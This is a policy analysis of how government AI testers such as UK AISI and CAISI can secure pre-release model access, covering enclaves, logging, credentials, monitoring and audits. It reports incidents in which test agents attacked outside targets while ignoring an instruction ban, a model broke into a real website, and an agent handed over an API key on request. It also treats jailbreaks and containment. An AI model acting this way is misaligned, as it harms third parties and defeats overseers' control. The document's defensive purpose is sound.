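The official said that US-first review had been the policy for every new frontier model. But according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords that AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release in September and had both Mythos and Fable before release. Both accounts can be true if US agencies went first and AISI still had time before launch. A short head start is easy to defend on security grounds, but it is harder to justify making AISI wait until after launch, at least for models that anyone can then buy.

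The request was probably both a security measure and a protectionist one. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. If he's right, officials may not see much difference between the two. The quick reversal suggests the US didn't consider the delay essential to its security. But the reversal followed lobbying, so the administration could change its mind again.

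### Sharing findings between governments

Testers can also pass on what they learn without sharing the model. The 2025 ministerial statement promised to share AISI's research with allies. In April 2026, the technology secretary said Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

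Thurnherr proposes that AI safety institutes ask two questions before sharing information with their international network: whether it includes a company's secrets, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or threaten national security. If both answers are no, as with testing standards, the institutes should share it. If either answer is yes, they should withhold it from the network for now, though they might still share it with one trusted ally. Unclear cases need a separate decision.

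Under this scheme, pre-release test results are too sensitive to share with the network until the model is out. Even then, sharing detailed results could damage the developer's trust. The scheme is sensible, but it only covers sharing between testing institutes. If France's institute passed a British finding to French intelligence, AISI and the developer might never find out.

### A hard example: an intelligence agency asks for a jailbreak

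Suppose AISI is testing an American model three weeks before release and finds a jailbreak that defeats all its safeguards against hacking. GCHQ asks for a copy and wants AISI to wait eight weeks before telling the developer.

Normally, AISI would tell the developer straight away. In another answer on Parallel Parliament, a minister said in March 2026 that AISI had found many vulnerabilities that developers addressed before release. If AISI agrees to wait, the model will go on sale with the flaw, and criminals will have five weeks to find and use it.

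GCHQ could want the jailbreak for defense, such as learning to recognize attackers who use it. It could also want to use the jailbreak itself. After the model's release, it could open an ordinary customer account under a false name and use the jailbreak to get hacking help that the developer meant to block. It would not need AISI's login, so the developer could search every log of the test and find no sign of diversion.

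Intelligence agencies already face this choice with ordinary software. Both the US and Britain have procedures for deciding whether to report a flaw to the company that can fix it or keep it for spying. The theft of the NSA's hacking tools shows the risk of keeping one. But both governments published these procedures before AISI and CAISI existed, and an invited tester has a stronger duty to report. AISI found the jailbreak only because the developer gave it access, and keeping it secret would use that cooperation against the developer and its customers.

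AISI should therefore refuse to delay reporting the flaw. GCHQ would lose a tool that might not have lasted long, since someone else could have found and reported the same flaw. AISI could still give GCHQ a copy of the report for defensive work if the developer agrees.

The choice is harder if GCHQ is watching a terrorist group that already has the jailbreak, and a fix would end the surveillance. Delaying the fix could save lives. But the developer might be able to fix the flaw for everyone except the accounts under surveillance, so telling the developer would still be the best option. If GCHQ can't trust the developer with the secret, a minister should make the decision, because AISI's testers can't weigh the intelligence against the risk to the public.

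## Where the test runs and who sees the record

In the jailbreak example, the developer at least had complete logs to search. Testers often want developers to keep no logs. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, UK AISI calls for "non-logging guarantees" to protect its tests, along with a helpful-only model and the ability to turn safeguards off. A developer that agreed to all three would be running its most dangerous model for testers whose requests it couldn't check.

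Testers have good reasons to ask for this. Some of their questions are classified. US agencies evaluate new models with a classified benchmarking process under the framework the White House finished in August, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Testers also worry that their questions will end up in training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models.

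Each side's secrecy makes the other less secure. If the developer keeps no logs, it has no record of what a thief does with the tester's key. If it keeps full logs, it accumulates dangerous questions and answers from every government it works with, and the testers may be unable to check how well it protects those records.

Secret questions also make the results hard to dispute. The Next Web noted that companies can't publicly evaluate or challenge the US framework's classified benchmarks. Without reading the questions, a developer can't tell whether a bad result comes from a dangerous model or a badly built test. Testers make mistakes, as the faulty instructions in AISI's July test show.

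### Four places to run a test

| | Who holds the weights | Who can read prompts and answers | Who can stop a run | What one breach exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's API, full logging | Developer | Tester and developer | Both | At the tester: the account and saved answers. At the developer: the logs of every test |
| Developer's API, logging limited or off | Developer | Tester; the developer only while the model is answering | Both, but the developer may not know that it should | The account and saved answers, with little record of what the thief asked |
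| Room or machine controlled by the developer | Developer | Tester, and the developer if it records the sessions | Both | Whatever is on that machine; no login works from outside |
| Government or classified facility with a copy of the model | Developer and government | Tester | Government | Weights, questions and answers together |

Full logging is the best choice when the questions aren't secret, but it doesn't catch everything. According to OpenAI, AISI found configuration flaws in OpenAI's products that let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation. A thief who knew of such a flaw could use the account without being flagged.

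Even with logging switched off, testers have to trust the developer not to save their questions, because an ordinary API's servers have to process the text of a question to answer it. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, write that zero-logging rules and contracts have long kept outside testers' questions confidential. *Double Blind Evals*, which all three also worked on, warns that questions can still leak into training by accident.

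Testing in a room at the developer's offices removes the risk of a stolen key. Charnock and colleagues list precautions that other industries use for such visits, including escorts, staff screening and rooms for reading documents on site. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a developer could show some material to only part of the visiting team, under a restrictive confidentiality agreement. But the developer controls the machine and could record everything the testers type, so the room is a poor place to ask classified questions. Testing there is also inconvenient, because AISI's most thorough tests take several weeks and the testers would have to work at the developer's offices throughout.

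Testing in a classified facility protects the questions best, but it leaves the model least protected. If the government has a copy of the weights, the developer cannot end access by cancelling a key. NIST says that CAISI's agreements support testing in classified environments, but it does not say whether the weights go there. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received an unprotected copy of a frontier model's weights just to keep a benchmark secret.

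In such a facility, only the government's own staff could notice and stop a misbehaving agent. UK AISI had no purpose-built monitoring when its agents attacked outsiders in July. It paused its riskiest cyber tests afterwards and now monitors evaluations in real time, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A facility that takes over the developer's job of watching agents needs at least real-time monitoring.

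### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave can hide the questions from the developer and the weights from the tester at the same time. In the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, a test goes like this:

1. One side rents a machine with an enclave from a cloud company and starts it. This gives that side one extra power, which is to switch the enclave off.
2. The chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The cloud company owns the machine but can't read the contents.
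3. The chip computes a short fingerprint of each layer of software as it loads. It signs the fingerprints with a private key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it. This is called attestation. Each side compares the fingerprints with those of the software it expected, and sends nothing if they differ.
4. The developer sends in the weights and the code that runs the model. The tester sends in the questions and the code for the test. Both use encrypted connections that end inside the enclave.
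5. Each side reviews the other's code. The enclave runs only code that both have approved.
6. The enclave runs the test, sends the agreed results to the agreed recipients and shuts down, which destroys the temporary key.

The code may itself be secret, which makes the review harder. The proposed solution lets each side black out parts of its code if a program confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. None of those functions can send data out of the enclave, so the other side can approve the code without reading all of it.

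The protection fails if the cloud company and the chip maker work together against the user. That is unlikely in a dispute between two companies, but a government may have legal power over both. The protection also fails if someone finds a flaw in the enclave. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which describes a prototype built on Amazon's enclaves, mentions several known kinds of attack, including one that uses side channels (indirect clues such as how long a calculation takes).

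An enclave also doesn't filter out harmful questions, so the approved code has to prevent misuse. If the code lets a tester type anything and read the answers, a malicious tester can get help with a weapon without the developer ever knowing. The code can prevent this by running a fixed list of questions through the model and releasing only the scores, so that the tester can't take away any dangerous answers.

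### The trial by OpenMined, AISI and Anthropic

AISI and Anthropic tried this in 2024 with software from OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds tools for working with other people's confidential data. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that Anthropic supplied the model, while AISI supplied biology questions, their answers, and the code that ran the questions on the model. The setup hid the questions from Anthropic and the model's weights from AISI, but Anthropic could read the evaluation code. The enclave produced certificates proving that it had run only code both sides had approved.

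None of the material was secret. The model was GPT-2, which OpenAI published in 2019, and the questions came from a public dataset. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's private models and that the test used only five rows of the dataset. The trial tested whether two organizations could agree on a computation and enforce the agreement, and they could.

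Beers and Toner say the evaluation took under two hours. OpenMined's team reports that writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, so people spent about 96% of the time reaching agreement. Half an hour is little time to spend on one large test, but it would be a serious obstacle for a tester who wanted to change the questions after every answer.

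The two accounts differ on how hard scaling up would be. Beers and Toner expected significant engineering work for the largest models but considered the basic research done. OpenMined's team still saw a research problem, because the timing of messages between chips in a large cluster could leak information about the model. AISI could also see GPT-2's full architecture, which a developer would want to hide in a real test. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave-based AI services, says even the size of the weights can be highly sensitive.

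### What has happened since

CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined in March 2026. It covers evaluations in which the data, model or benchmark has to stay confidential, including for national security, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026).

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first tests in which both the model's weights and the test questions were actually secret. It supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller proprietary models. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested it with unreleased questions from the industry group MLCommons, on subjects including biological weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used its own private questions about harmful content. Google could see neither the questions nor the answers, and the testers couldn't see the weights, according to OpenMined's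 *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

These tests are much better evidence than the 2024 trial, but the testers still had to trust Google a good deal. The model's software had proprietary parts that the team couldn't replace in time, so outsiders couldn't inspect all of it. AVERI knew this and accepted it. The enclave also ran on Google's cloud, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation, so the testers relied on Google to confirm that their questions were hidden from Google. A government with classified questions should insist on a different host, as in the 2024 trial, which ran on Microsoft's cloud.

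The tests used a single H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so it needs at least 13 such chips. Trask and colleagues name large clusters as their next step. They cite a computing overhead of less than 5% for the encryption, and see legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck.

They also speculate that enclaves could help contain advanced models, because a model that altered its own software would change the fingerprint and stop the machine. This wouldn't have stopped the attacks in July, because AISI had given Mythos 5 an internet connection, so it didn't need to alter its software.

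### Partial logs

Enclaves suit tests that the developer and the government testers can agree on beforehand. For live testing through an API, the two sides can compromise on what the developer records and who may read those records.

The lightest option is to record only metadata, such as which credential sent a request, when, from where and how long the text was. This would catch a thief who uses the account heavily, as in the METR case, or anyone who uses an account after its test has ended. It would miss a thief who works through the tester's computer and asks 30 biology questions during office hours. It would also miss most diversion by officials, because their logins and working hours look normal.

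The developer could instead keep the full text in an encrypted log, to be opened only if something goes wrong. The developer, the tester and a judge with a security clearance could each hold part of the key, with any two parts enough to open the log. The developer then couldn't read it alone, and a tester suspected of diversion couldn't block access, as it could if opening the log required both the developer and the tester.

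A sealed log lets the government see what a thief learned and judge how serious the theft was, though it doesn't stop the theft. It may also deter officials who know that someone could read the record later. Nobody will open the log until someone suspects a problem, so it works best alongside metadata or alerts. The log could also be stolen, so a sealed copy of classified questions needs nearly the same protection as the originals.

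Automated alerts can catch some misuse as it happens, without anyone at the developer reading the requests. The developer's normal classifiers are little use here, because the test sets them off. Suppose a biology test sends 10,000 requests, the classifier flags 9,500 of them, and a thief adds 20 more. Nobody will find those 20 by going through the flags. An alert for anything other than biology works better. If it wrongly flags 0.5% of the test questions, it produces 50 false alarms, and a reviewer checking the alerts will probably notice a thief's requests for hacking help.

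A thief who asks about biology would still get through. To catch such a thief, the software could hold a list of the tester's questions and flag any other request. AISI designs and approves its tests before it gets the model, so it could supply a list for its automated tests. But it adjusts the wording once it has access, so the software would have to allow small changes. Experts who improvise their questions could not supply a list.

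The tester will want proof that the alert software doesn't pass the questions on. Running the software in an enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), could provide that proof. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, suggests that enclaves may allow both verification and privacy, because outsiders can check which code is running while the data stays private.

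Alerts for any command aimed at an address outside the test network might also have caught the July attack on the first day. The agent's commands were part of the model's output, so they passed through the developer's servers. Metadata would only have shown a busy account, which is normal for a cyber test.

The developer could also have a few employees with security clearances read the complete log. This is the best way to catch diversion, because a person who knows the purpose of the test can ask why it includes questions about one foreign ministry's routers. It would also catch a thief's biology questions, though perhaps only days later. However, the government grants the clearances, and in a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Defense Department, it could withdraw them from the employees monitoring it. A British tester would have to clear people who work for an American company,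 which could be slow.

### A classified biology test on a helpful-only model

Suppose CAISI wants to ask an unreleased helpful-only model 400 questions about biological weapons, 50 of which draw on classified knowledge (the numbers are invented).

The 350 unclassified questions can go through the developer's API. The developer keeps a sealed log, and alert software immediately flags any request that isn't on the list. If the developer has set the system to suspend the key automatically after an alert, someone who steals the key and asks their own questions gets one answer at most. Without the alert, the thief could get all their answers in an evening, and the developer could only use the sealed log to assess the damage afterward.

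CAISI can't send the 50 classified questions that way, and it shouldn't take them to a room at the developer's offices, where the company controls the machine. It could ask for a copy of the model in a classified facility, but 50 questions don't justify the risk that one breach there could expose both the weights of a helpful-only model and the government's own questions about biological weapons.

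An enclave on a machine inside the classified facility would be safer. Enclaves normally protect a customer's data from the company that owns the machine, but this one would mainly protect the developer's weights from the government. The developer would rely on the chip to withstand people who can take the machine apart and whose government can pressure the chip's manufacturer. The developer could reasonably ask that one of its own cleared employees attend the test and watch the machine being shut down.

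The two sides also have to decide what leaves the enclave. AISI often has a language model grade answers against a checklist written by experts. If CAISI ran such a grader inside the enclave, the 50 grades could leave without any dangerous text. CAISI would still need to check the grader, for example by releasing a few randomly chosen answers to cleared biologists. If the grader got 15 of the 50 answers wrong, a sample of five would miss all the errors about 15% of the time, and a sample of ten about 2% of the time. Ten answers are probably worth releasing, but they would need the same protection as the classified questions.

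The testers would lose the chance to follow up on a strange answer. The approved code could allow one of the biologists two follow-up questions per answer, but then a larger amount of dangerous text would leave the enclave, and the developer wouldn't know what the biologist had asked.

This arrangement may not be available yet for the largest models, since the Google tests used a small model on one chip. CAISI could simply drop the 50 questions, but Hurel and colleagues recommend not letting security concerns get in the way of safety-critical evaluation. It could instead write unclassified questions that require the same skills. AISI already considers such substitutes when a direct test would be too dangerous, and says that testers have to check them carefully. Biologists with security clearances could check them by comparing each new question with the one it replaces. If they were satisfied,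 all 400 questions could go through the API, and the government would not need a copy of the model.

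## Securing the testers' accounts, infrastructure and staff

Even when the weights stay with the developer, the tester has to protect the credentials, the machines that use them, the model's saved answers and the people with access to all three. Most of the measures are ordinary computer security, but they are harder to apply here because the account needs unusual permissions for a short time and the developer can't inspect a government's offices and networks.

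### The RUSI controls

Hurel and colleagues list controls for every risk in their taxonomy except model manipulation. This is a shortened version:

| Risk | Technical controls | Procedures | Contract terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Watermarked answers, secure enclaves, systems that block exports | Access limited to the test, session logs, rules for storing transcripts, staff screening | Protection of intellectual property, destruction of data |
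| Capability reconstruction | Separated systems, an API limited to the task | Need-to-know approval, review of query patterns | No competing use, no saving of answers for distillation |
| Safety bypass | Isolated fine-tuning | Coordinated disclosure of flaws, a time limit on attacks | Responsible disclosure |
| Weaponization | Access tiers based on clearance or the test's scope | Vetting of evaluators | Dangerous abilities reported to the developer within a set number of hours |
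| Accidental exposure | Tools that detect leaking data | Security training, a plan for unexpected discoveries | Duty to report incidents |
| Credential compromise | Multifactor logins, hardware keys, minimal rights | Security training, monitoring for unusual use | Duty to report breaches, a security assessment before access |
| Access persistence | Automatic expiry | Regular checks, checklists for ending access and for leavers | End dates, a search for dormant accounts |

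They make the developer solely responsible for every technical control and for the procedures against capability reconstruction. The developer and evaluator share responsibility for everything else.

A government tester can't leave all of its security to the developer, though a small evaluator that does everything on the developer's systems could. A developer can require a hardware key on its own login page, but it can't monitor a ministry's network, decide who gets a security clearance or search government storage for old transcripts. The tester has to do these things itself.

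Sharing a task also makes it easy for each side to assume the other is doing it. If both are supposed to look for dormant accounts, the agreement should specify one person on each side to do it, and when.

### Accounts

Each tester should have a personal login instead of sharing one with the team. The developer can then see in the logs whose login each request came from, and can cancel one person's access without stopping the test.

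Testers should log in with a hardware key, a small device that signs a message tied to the website's real address. A fake login page has a different address, so a tester who falls for one gives the attacker nothing useful.

Test software usually runs without anyone logging in. It identifies itself with an API key or a similar secret called a token, which an attacker can copy. Hurel and colleagues report that in August 2025, attackers stole the tokens that a chatbot from the company Salesloft used to reach Salesloft customers' Salesforce data. The attackers used the tokens to take large volumes of data, and Salesloft said the attackers were looking for more credentials.

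Tokens that expire quickly limit the damage from this kind of theft. If the software gets a new token every hour, a thief who copies one at a random moment can use it for half an hour on average, compared with three weeks in the METR case. However, short-lived tokens don't help if the thief controls the machine that requests them.

The developer can also accept requests only from the tester's own network address. If a thief tries a stolen key from anywhere else, the request fails and alerts the developer that someone has copied the key. This rule would probably have prevented the METR theft, because the researcher's key wouldn't have worked on a personal server.

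Each test should have its own credential, and the relaxed settings should apply to that credential rather than to the tester's organization. For a hacking test, the developer would switch off only the cyber classifier, and only for that test's credential. When the credential expired, its exemption from bans would end too, so nobody would have to remember to turn enforcement back on.

Developers often limit usage per minute, but a limit on total usage for the test gives better protection if an account is stolen. A biology test with 400 questions, 10 attempts at each and 2,000 tokens per answer needs 8 million tokens, so the developer could set the limit at 12 million to leave a 50% margin. A thief using a million tokens a minute would reach that limit in 12 minutes, which would still be too late to stop them from getting biological advice.

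The developer should set the expiry date when it creates the credential and require a new request for any extension. Otherwise the account stays open unless someone remembers to close it during the busiest days of a model release.

The developer and the tester also both need to be able to stop a test at any hour, including at night. After the incidents in July, OpenAI said it would review how it assesses outside testers' requests for internet access and what conditions should stop a test, according to Paubox's *AI safety institute discloses cases of models acting without authorization*. Cancelling the credential for the model stops an agent from choosing its next step, because each step needs a response from the model. It doesn't stop programs the agent has already started, so the tester also has to be able to disconnect the machines running them.

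### Networks and machines

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after its AI agents attacked outsiders in July. On October 1, 2026, AISI announced that it could resume most of its evaluations that week. Several of its teams had worked on changes with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, which also helped improve how AISI makes decisions about risk during tests.

UK AISI tightened internet access for its cyber ranges. It says all its other evaluations already had detailed network controls. Staff must now justify each internet connection. AISI also introduced live monitoring that can flag or block actions outside the test's scope.

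Third, AISI changed how it designs tests. It now assumes that a capable model may try to go beyond its task, and limits in advance what such a model could do. It also promised extra checks that each task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it by the intended route. These checks should catch faulty instructions like those in July, which led some agents to the false conclusion that they had to go beyond the challenge's scope to solve it.

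These are the right changes for the July incident because they would work whether or not the model behaved well. But AISI calls them only the first phase of its work, and some tests were still on hold. The changes also mainly restrict the agent. Someone who stole a tester's login could read the model's answers and use them elsewhere, even if the agent couldn't reach the internet.

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's electronic spying and cyber defense agency, published guidance on the same problem on November 12, about six weeks after AISI resumed testing. ASD's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) covers cyber tests in which agents can run code or use networks, and tests with safeguards reduced or disabled. ASD's main recommendations are to:

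- work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access;
- limit permissions and use short-lived credentials that operators can quickly revoke;
- test the emergency shutdown and make sure that operators can isolate systems;
- fix weaknesses and use the lessons from incidents in later tests.

ASD also warns against relying only on prompts or the model's own safeguards. The July test supports this, since Mythos 5 usually ignored a ban in its instructions.

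The guidance is for businesses as well as governments and mainly covers agents that get out of their operators' control, but some of its measures also work against thieves. For example, being able to revoke a credential in seconds helps whether an agent or a criminal is misusing it.

ASD's broader advice on agents includes human approval for high-impact actions, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*. Nobody can approve each of the thousands of commands an agent runs in a hacking test, but a tester could require approval only for connections that leave the simulated network, which should be rare.

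An isolated network still needs one connection to the developer's API. The safest arrangement is to put the API key on a separate machine, called a gateway, that passes the agent's requests to the developer, so the agent never has the key. In the METR theft, the attacker got the key by asking an agent for it, which wouldn't have worked with a gateway.

Testers should also check that the targets in their simulations don't share names with real ones. In a hacking exercise run by the security firm Irregular, a configuration error gave the model access to the public internet. The fictional target had the same name as a real website, and the model, made by OpenAI, broke into the real site, according to Hexnode, a company that sells device-management software. Blocking outside connections would have prevented the break-in.

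### Transcripts and other records

Saved answers need separate, encrypted storage, with access granted separately for each test. Records about the developer's defenses belong there too, including the non-public tools and safeguard details that AISI received from OpenAI and Anthropic. Software can reduce the risk of a mix-up like the one in METR's transcript database by labeling each transcript with the model it came from and blocking attempts to copy it into the wrong place.

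Deleting transcripts is the only protection that still works if someone later breaks in, but it also destroys evidence. AISI and Anthropic both relied on old transcripts to look for earlier misconduct. A tester could delete the dangerous biology answers once experts have graded them and keep the scores. Hacking transcripts are worth keeping longer, on storage without a network connection. They show what the agents did, and the attacks in them become less useful as companies fix the flaws.

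### Staff and contractors

Vetting is meant to identify staff who might sell their access or be pressured over debts or secret ties abroad. It doesn't prevent honest mistakes like the one at METR. It is also little use against diversion, because the state that vets the staff would be the one misusing the access.

Limiting how many people have access helps in every case. If each person has a 1% chance of losing control of a login in a given year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one loss is about 6% with six people and 45% with 60. Many staff don't need to use the model. A biologist who grades answers needs only the transcripts, and an engineer who maintains the test software can try it on a public model.

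Some actions are too dangerous for anyone to be able to take alone, such as removing a biology filter, opening an internet connection or copying transcripts out of protected storage. UK AISI writes that it can disable developers' cyber filters because it is a trusted testing partner. If its staff can do this from their own accounts, an attacker who takes over one may be able to do it too, unless a second person has to approve the change.

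The second person who approves a change to the filters should work for the developer. Two officials who report to the same manager can do little to stop that manager from using the access for something other than testing. The developer's employee may not know what the officials intend, but can ask why a hacking test needs the biology filter off.

Contractors should follow the same rules as staff, since the reported Mythos Preview leak and the Treasury breach both went through outside companies. The simplest solution is for contractors to work on the tester's machines under their own names, so that they hold no keys. If they must use their own systems, the tester should assess them first, as Hurel and colleagues recommend for evaluators.

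The tester should cancel staff members' access on the day they leave or move to another project. Those who move are easier to overlook because they still work there. Cancelling access is easy if every system uses one central login, but closing someone's government account doesn't disable keys they created directly on a developer's website.

### Standards for protecting weights

Hurel and colleagues say that their controls draw mostly on research about protecting closed models and their weights. When they wrote, no shared international standard existed for giving outsiders access, and developers were deciding case by case. A government tester might therefore be tempted to adopt a standard written for protecting weights.

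Staff vetting, hardware keys, two-person approval and isolated networks protect a tester's account in much the same way as they protect model weights.

Measures for protecting the weights file don't carry over to protecting the model's answers. A common defense is to limit how much data can leave the machines that store the weights. At a limit of one gigabyte an hour, a 1,000-gigabyte model would take almost six weeks to get out, and someone would probably notice. But forty long answers about a biological weapon might take up 240 kilobytes, which would get out in less than a second. A secure enclave alone wouldn't stop the answers from getting out either.

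Model weights need protection for as long as they are valuable, whereas a tester's account may be needed for only two weeks. A standard for accounts should therefore cover expiry, filter settings and unusual use in much more detail than a standard for weights. For hacking tests, it could be less demanding than the weights standard because cancelling a stolen account limits the damage, but it should be almost as strict for biology tests with the filters off.

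AISI is working with developers on best practice for building frontier models, and its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says this work could later inform formal standards. A similar effort on securing testers' accounts would save each tester from negotiating the same protections with every developer.

### What the measures cost

Cutting off internet access makes hacking tests less realistic. A human attacker can look up a flaw published last week, but an isolated agent has only its training data and what the testers provide. Its score may therefore be too low, which is the error that safeguard-free access is supposed to prevent. A store of approved tools and copied web pages can close much of the gap. To estimate what remains, the tester could run a few attempts with a supervised connection and compare the scores.

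Security checks also use up testing time, and testers sometimes have only a week. Two days of account setup would take 40% of a five-day test but only 10% of a 20-day one. Two-person approval can also be slow, because a request made at 10 a.m. in London reaches San Francisco at 2 a.m.

The two sides can avoid most of this delay by registering network addresses, vetting staff and agreeing on a schedule of filter settings before the model is ready. They can't plan for every surprise, so the developer should have someone on call who can approve a change within an hour.

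Live monitoring requires staff outside office hours. The misconduct in July began on a Saturday, and AISI's alert came on the Tuesday. A tester that can't staff the weekend should pause its agents on Friday evening, even if it loses two days of a short test.

Clearances make hiring harder. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with bringing top technical talent into government even though it pays less than private companies. Those recruits can easily find other work while they wait for a clearance, and some foreign researchers may not qualify for one. A better policy would require high clearances only for classified questions and the most dangerous settings, and ordinary background checks for everyone else. But some of the best researchers would then be unable to check the most important results.

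Hardware keys, named logins and automatic expiry cost almost nothing by comparison, so there is little excuse for a test without them.

### A two-week test by six people

Suppose a government tester wants to find out how well an unreleased helpful-only model can hack. Six people will work on the test for two weeks. All the numbers are invented.

1. **Request.** Three weeks before the test, the team leader writes down what it needs. There are 40 challenges with five attempts at each, and an attempt can use up to 500,000 output tokens, which makes 100 million in total. The leader asks for the cyber classifier to be off and every other filter to stay on.
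2. **Approval.** A manager outside the team and a named employee of the developer both approve the request. The developer creates one credential with limits of 120 million tokens for the whole test, 15 million a day and 30,000 a minute. It works from a single network address and expires at 6 p.m. on the second Friday.
3. **Setup.** The tester stores the credential on a gateway, which exchanges it for a new token every hour. All six people log in with hardware keys, but only two engineers can start runs. The other four, including a contractor, can only read transcripts on the tester's machines.
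4. **Rehearsal.** The engineers use a public model to check that the software works. They solve each challenge by the intended route, confirm that the simulated network can't reach an outside website, and try the off switch.
5. **Testing.** Software blocks any connection out of the simulated network and alerts the person on duty. The agents stop in the evening and at weekends. On the fourth day they need a software manual, so an engineer copies it into the store of approved tools instead of opening the internet. On the sixth day one of the transcript readers leaves for another job, and the tester cancels that person's login the same afternoon.
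6. **Closure.** The credential expires on the second Friday. The developer's employee tries it to make sure that it no longer works. The tester moves the transcripts to encrypted storage, deletes the working copies and sets a date for reviewing what is left.

What a thief could still do depends on what they stole:

| What the thief has | The most they can get | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of an hourly token | Nothing | The token doesn't work from another address, and the attempt alerts the developer |
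| Control of an engineer's laptop for one hour | 1.8 million tokens, or three full attempts at a hacking task | The limit per minute |
| Control of the gateway for one day | 15 million tokens, or 30 full attempts | The daily limit |
| Control of the gateway for the whole test | 120 million tokens, or 240 full attempts | The total limit and the expiry date |

The last case requires the thief to go unnoticed for two weeks. A thief who controls the gateway can falsify its records but not the developer's, so the two sides should compare their token counts every evening. The engineers would probably also notice that their own runs kept hitting the daily limit.

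Even the worst case is far better than the raised-limit account in the distillation example, which gave the thief 250 times as many tokens in three weeks.

The second case is the hardest to prevent because the thief is using a real engineer's session from the right address, and the requests look like part of a hacking test. The simulated network blocks the agent from attacking anyone outside, but the thief can copy the code the agent writes and run it elsewhere. Three attempts with the best available model might be enough to break into one difficult target.

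The same hour would be worse in a biology test, because 1.8 million tokens is 900 answers at 2,000 tokens each, many more than the thief would need. A limit low enough to stop the thief would also stop the test, so a biology test also needs the alert for questions that aren't on the tester's list.

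## Auditing government testers

Most of the measures for securing accounts depend on the tester's staff doing what they promised, such as deleting transcripts or cancelling the login of someone who has left. An audit should check whether staff kept these promises, used the access only for the agreed tests, and closed every account afterwards. It should also check whether the controls worked.

A security audit of a government tester differs from the tester's evaluation of a model. AISI could measure a model's hacking ability accurately and still leave six logins open. It also differs from an audit of a developer. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Those auditors will examine the companies, not AISI or CAISI.

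### What an auditor would check

The easiest part of the audit is checking that old accounts have been closed. The auditor compares the developer's list of working credentials and special permissions with the tester's list of current tests and staff. Any login not tied to both a current test and a current employee is leftover access. The comparison needs no security clearance and takes perhaps a day, so the developer and tester should do it after every test.

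The auditor should check the controls by trying to get around them. They could connect from an outside network with a copied key, ask for a filter change with only one approval, or try to save a harmless test transcript in the wrong database. Reading the tester's security policy isn't enough. METR already had strict rules about sensitive transcripts when some ended up in a database for public models.

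Checking what the access was used for is much harder. Suppose officials add 20 requests of their own to a test with 10,000. An auditor who reads 200 requests at random has about a 33% chance of seeing at least one of the 20, and would have to read about 1,400 for a 95% chance. An auditor who does see one might still mistake it for part of the test.

For hacking tests, the auditor can instead trace what happened to the results. The auditor lists the flaws the model found in real software and checks whether the tester reported each one to someone who could fix it. A missing report may be an oversight, or an intelligence agency may have kept the flaw secret. To find out whether officials used results as leverage, the auditor needs a record of everyone outside the tester who received them, and has to interview staff about informal requests.

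### Who could do it

| Auditor | Independence from the tester | Clearance | Skill | Power to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | High, but it has a stake in the test's result | Few staff | Knows its own logs, can't see the tester's systems | Yes, within its agreement and secrecy law |
| Tester's own security team | Low | Yes | High | Only if managers agree |
| National cybersecurity agency | Partial | Yes | High on networks | Limited by secrecy |
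| Inspector general or national audit office | Fairly high | Some staff | High on controls, less certain on AI | Yes, except for secret material |
| Legislature | High | Some members and staff | Low, but it can call experts | Yes, except for secret material |
| Outside body | Depends on who pays it | Rarely | High if it tests models itself | Whatever its agreement allows |

The tester's own security team will usually notice a problem first, as AISI's did in July, but it can't credibly investigate its own director. A national cybersecurity agency knows more about defending networks, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has two conflicts of interest. It helped AISI redesign its tests after July, so it would be checking its own advice. It is also part of GCHQ, one of the agencies most likely to benefit from diversion.

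In the US, the Federal Information Security Modernization Act already requires a yearly independent evaluation of each agency's information security, normally by its inspector general. The Commerce Department's inspector general could therefore examine CAISI without a new law. However, these evaluations test only a sample of an agency's systems, so a small office could go unexamined for years. The president can also dismiss inspectors general, and President Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025. GAO is safer from such pressure because it works for Congress, and its covert tests of chatbots show that it has staff who can work with AI models.

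Britain's National Audit Office examines government departments on behalf of Parliament. It has investigated computer security before, including the effect of the WannaCry attack on the health service. Parliament can ask questions in public, but one Commons committee waited almost two months for AISI to reply to a meeting request and would struggle to get AISI's logs. The Intelligence and Security Committee can see secret material and oversees GCHQ, though the prime minister can remove passages from its reports.

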